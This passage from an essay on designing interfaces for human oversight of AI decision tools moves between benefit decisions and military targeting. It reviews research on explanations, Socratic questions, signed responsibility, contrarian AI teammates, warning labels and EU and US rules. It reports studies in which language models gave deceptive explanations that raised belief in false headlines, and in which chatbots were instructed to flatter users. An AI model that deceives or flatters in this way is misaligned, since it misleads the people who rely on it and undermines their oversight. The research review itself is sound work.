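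The line about overtime is probably the most useful. If overtime explains the £55, Dana still qualifies, and Priya should keep paying her regardless of how she feels about the family. The plain verb and the mention of the missed payment make it hard for Priya to mistake stopping the benefit for filing, even when stopping it is right. Since detail about an act weakened the effect of a euphemism in the euphemism experiments, the office might be able to keep the word "cease" with little harm, provided the rest of the notice stays.

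No published trial appears to have tested a notice like this on caseworkers. A good trial would count benefits wrongly continued as well as benefits wrongly stopped. Otherwise, a notice that made Priya reject every recommendation would seem humane despite being useless. The tool would also have to make plenty of mistakes during the trial. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a suitable design that used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right only 60 percent of the time, and participants saw its answer alone, with an expert's explanation, or with a probability for each option. Caseworkers could similarly see the code alone, with the reasons, or with the tool's error rate.

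Choosing which true facts to show can persuade the operator. If the tool mentioned children only when it recommended stopping a benefit, it would favour families. The office could avoid that by showing the same fields in every case, whatever the recommendation. Even then, a notice about Mr Cole, who is 56 and lives alone, would be less touching than Dana's, though he may have just as much to lose. And if the budget is fixed, money that the office wrongly pays to either of them is unavailable to a family on the waiting list, whom neither notice mentions.

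Psychologists call this pull towards a particular, visible person the identifiable victim effect. The office could limit it by splitting the decision into two steps. Priya would first judge whether the payslip proves that Dana no longer qualifies, without seeing anything about the children. She would then read the rest of the case before approving the stop to Dana's payments. This takes longer, but it keeps sympathy out of the eligibility judgment while still showing Priya the family her decision affects.

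The risk of manipulation is greater if a language model writes the notice. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), 589 people judged news headlines with an AI's help. Deceptive explanations persuaded them more than honest ones did, and increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict with no explanation did. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) cite earlier research suggesting that simply including an explanation can increase trust, whether or not the AI deserves it. A fluent paragraph about Dana could therefore make a wrong recommendation harder to refuse than "ELIG-R7" would. The safest notice is probably a dull, fixed template that the software fills from records, with a link from each statement to its document and a visible blank where no record exists.

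Reading about sixty households a day might also wear Priya down, even though ages and payment dates are much milder than the video that drone crews watch. The office could reduce her caseload rather than show her less about each household. That would be more expensive than any wording change, but it would also give her time to check the payslips.

### Questions instead of explanations

The question in Dana's notice has a different purpose from the facts around it. It leaves the reader to draw the conclusion that an explanation would supply. Like the descriptive flag in the crisis-hotline experiment, it also leaves the reader to decide what to do.

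*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared AI-generated questions with AI-generated explanations in a study of 204 people, who judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. In an invented example, the statement is "My neighbour claims benefits and drives a new car, so people on benefits are well off." An explaining AI would state that one case cannot support a general claim. A questioning AI might ask, "Does one person's car show how well off other claimants are?" People recognised flawed statements better with the questions than with explanations or no feedback. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want to check other sources.

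That last result is the most promising for operators, because much of the danger in a model's summary comes from what it omits. But the task tested logic, and someone can reason well about a case without caring what happens to the person in it. The AI that gave explanations was also always correct, so the comparison doesn't show how people handle a bad explanation or a misleading question. For example, "Why didn't Dana declare her overtime?" presupposes that Dana worked overtime and concealed it.

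*Questions* (2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that would question people about a pending decision and the AI tool's recommendation. Because it is hard to write good questions for every case, the paper also offers a taxonomy to help designers write them. It draws on Socratic questioning and on research into explaining AI to its users. As a proposal, it doesn't show whether the questions would improve decisions.

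Military designers have considered something similar to keep operators alert. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes a British defence ministry suggestion that interfaces should have operators search for specified objects or explore anomalies. Other designs would send text messages prompting operators to check the system's status. Mica Endsley, an expert on operators' awareness of their surroundings, told Puscas that operators need meaningful tasks. By that standard, the question about Dana's usual pay is worth asking only if Priya can telephone the employer and act on the answer, rather than having to approve the case within 20 seconds anyway.

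### Accepting responsibility by name

Another approach is to have operators put their names to the decision. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed a "responsibility advisor" for people about to send out an armed robot. The robot could fire by itself within set rules, so it was not a decision tool, but the advisor's screens could also work with one.

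The operator first enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, which the software verifies, and then picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor next displays, one at a time and in plain text, each "obligation" that would require the robot to use lethal force. The operator must accept each one, and also sees a related case from the news, with its ethical issues and the relevant laws of war. Any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training appear in the same way. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

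The typed name directly addresses displaced responsibility, since the operator cannot easily claim later that the machine decided. The news cases remind the operator what has happened to people in similar situations, which a list of rules would not do.

Arkin and colleagues made it harder for an operator to make an armed robot fire than to stop it from firing. To fire when the robot's rules forbid it, the operator must read an explanation of each rule that firing would break and tick it off, and a second authorised person must agree. The system then notifies higher authorities. To stop the robot from firing, one operator can act immediately, without giving a reason. A benefits office could copy this design by letting caseworkers continue a payment with one click but requiring reasons before they stop it. The office would then wrongly cut off fewer families, but it would probably let more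 incorrect payments continue, since busy caseworkers tend to take the easier option.

The published test of the advisor was only a feasibility check. One experimenter played an untrained user and tried two missions based on real events. In one, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly displayed that the user was obliged to fire on such targets but prohibited from firing near cultural property. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments on whether the advisor made people follow the laws of war more closely, but the 2009 paper has no results from them.

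The advisor's vocabulary should also be tested. Arkin and colleagues used "obligation" to restrict killing. They thought a robot should fire only if its mission required it, not whenever the law allowed it. But an operator could easily read the word as a duty to fire. Someone who ticks a box marked "obligation" may feel like Bandura's functionary, who is scrupulous about duty and indifferent to its effects. The rule requiring two people has a similar weakness, since each may rely on the other to object.

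Accepting a statement is also much easier than giving a reason, so a stricter form would have Priya explain in a sentence why she believes that Dana's usual income is above the limit. Two findings support this indirectly, though neither concerns a caseworker's moral judgment. In the flight simulation that Cummings cites, people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors. People who had to write explicit rules for a machine also cheated less than those who gave it a vague goal. But staff under pressure would soon learn which stock sentence is accepted, and a language model could write a different one for every case. An office that wanted real reasons would have to read a sample of them and talk to the people who wrote them.

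A signature may also protect the organisation more than the person affected by the decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what a fully autonomous robot does. Arkin and colleagues reply that the problem is solvable if people explicitly accept responsibility at every step. That works only if those people can understand and change what happens. An analyst who has 20 seconds and no access to the evidence can type a name on the form but has no means of exercising the responsibility it records.

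### An assistant that argues the other side

Operators might also do better with a system that openly disagrees with them. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) put 217 university students into online groups to discuss how to program a self-driving car that could save either its passenger or ten pedestrians. Some groups had three people. Others had two people and a GPT-5 teammate that was either supportive or contrarian. The contrarian version questioned ideas and raised alternatives. The researchers hid that the teammate was an AI, and most participants did not notice. Participants gave their own answers before and after the ten-minute discussion.

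| Measure | Three people | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of claims with a reason or qualification | 76% | 86% | 77% |
| Words about care or harm | 7.84% | 7.25% | 8.25% |
| Estimated chance of changing one's decision | 17% | 21% | 30% |

The supportive AI improved people's reasoning compared with the all-human groups, but the contrarian AI did not. Jin and colleagues conclude that the contrarian modestly broadened the moral discussion, but the evidence is weak. The significant result was that words about care became more common relative to words about authority, mostly because people used fewer authority words while their use of care words hardly changed.

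Participants changed their decisions most often with the contrarian, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate was 30 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 51 percent, so the experiment was too small to show whether a contrarian changes minds. The dilemma also has no agreed answer, so a changed decision was not necessarily a better one.

An operator's situation differs in ways that could matter. An honest employer would tell staff that the objector is a machine instructed to object, and they might then discount whatever it produces. The objector would also need facts about the case, since without Dana's payslips it could only offer generalities about poverty. A true contrarian opposes whatever the operator prefers, so if Priya wanted to keep paying Dana, it would argue for stopping. A designer who wants someone to speak for the family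 has to make the assistant an advocate, which may be fairer to the family but is no longer neutral. The supportive AI's better result suggests another option, an assistant that helps Priya explain her view and asks for the evidence behind it.

### Warning people about the AI

A warning label is much cheaper than an advocate, and legislators have taken an interest in the idea. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people, each of whom discussed a real conflict from their life with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no warning, and the rest saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat throughout. The table gives the effects in standard deviations compared with no banner, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

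| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No detectable change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| It is AI and may agree with you when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, plus harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

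The two explicit banners made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. They did not reliably change how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. So an agency that surveyed its staff after adding a warning might find them sceptical of the tool and wrongly conclude that the tool no longer influenced them.

Ibrahim and colleagues sometimes make the stronger claim that warnings do not reduce people's susceptibility at all. They had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were right, the data did not rule out that improvement with either explicit banner. A small benefit is still possible, though it would be little to rely on if the warning were an office's main safeguard.

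One proposed explanation is that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The banners did not change that feeling. People may also believe that chatbots flatter others but not them. A specific warning might therefore work better than a general one. If Priya sees "This summary leaves out two letters from Dana", she can open the letters, but "AI can make mistakes" gives her nothing specific to check.

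Operators can also learn to ignore frequent warnings, which this experiment could not examine because each person had a single conversation. Clinicians who see many drug alerts, most of them irrelevant, tend to dismiss them, which is known as alert fatigue. Commanders in the Iran campaign reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. The usual remedy is to warn rarely and only about something specific to the case. For the most serious gaps, the tool could withhold the approve button until someone resolves the doubt, as Arkin's two-person rule does for a forbidden shot. But this safeguard matters most when commanders are in a hurry, so it works only if they cannot switch it off then.

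### What the rules require

European law comes closest to regulating a notice like Dana's. The EU's AI Act treats software that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let those people understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

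Article 14 does not prescribe the wording an interface must use. "ELIG-R7" could arguably satisfy it if Priya's training covered the code and she had a working override. Automation bias is the only psychological failure the article names, and it has no equivalent requirement for staff who understand a harm but stop caring about it. A regulator could still argue that Priya cannot interpret "cease" correctly without knowing what will happen to the family, but that would be a strained reading of the text.

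Article 14 is also not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Most of the technical standards, which could specify what a good interface looks like, are still in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality. The Act exempts exclusively military systems, so it would not apply to Lavender or Maven in any case.

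The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Its 2012 version, which Puscas quotes, required interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to provide traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The January 2023 update requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no standard for what a screen should call a person or a strike. Puscas warns that people can misread a demand for clear interfaces as a demand for simple ones, which may only hide the complexity. Trained staff would easily understand a target code, but it would leave out nearly everything that Dana's notice adds.

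The directive's scope is also limited. According to *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A decision tool falls outside this definition because it leaves that choice to a person. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which may point out possible targets for an operator to choose from, but it is less clear whether it covers planning software that isn't part of a weapon.

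The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has no legal power over armies, but governments take its advice on the laws of war seriously. A 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recommended controlling autonomous weapons by limiting the weapon itself, for example to certain types of target, limiting where armies use it, and keeping people able to supervise it. On military AI more broadly, including decision tools, the ICRC says software should support human judgment, not replace it. That would rule out the practice Abraham's sources described of treating a machine's list as an order, but the army could still choose how to label the people on it.
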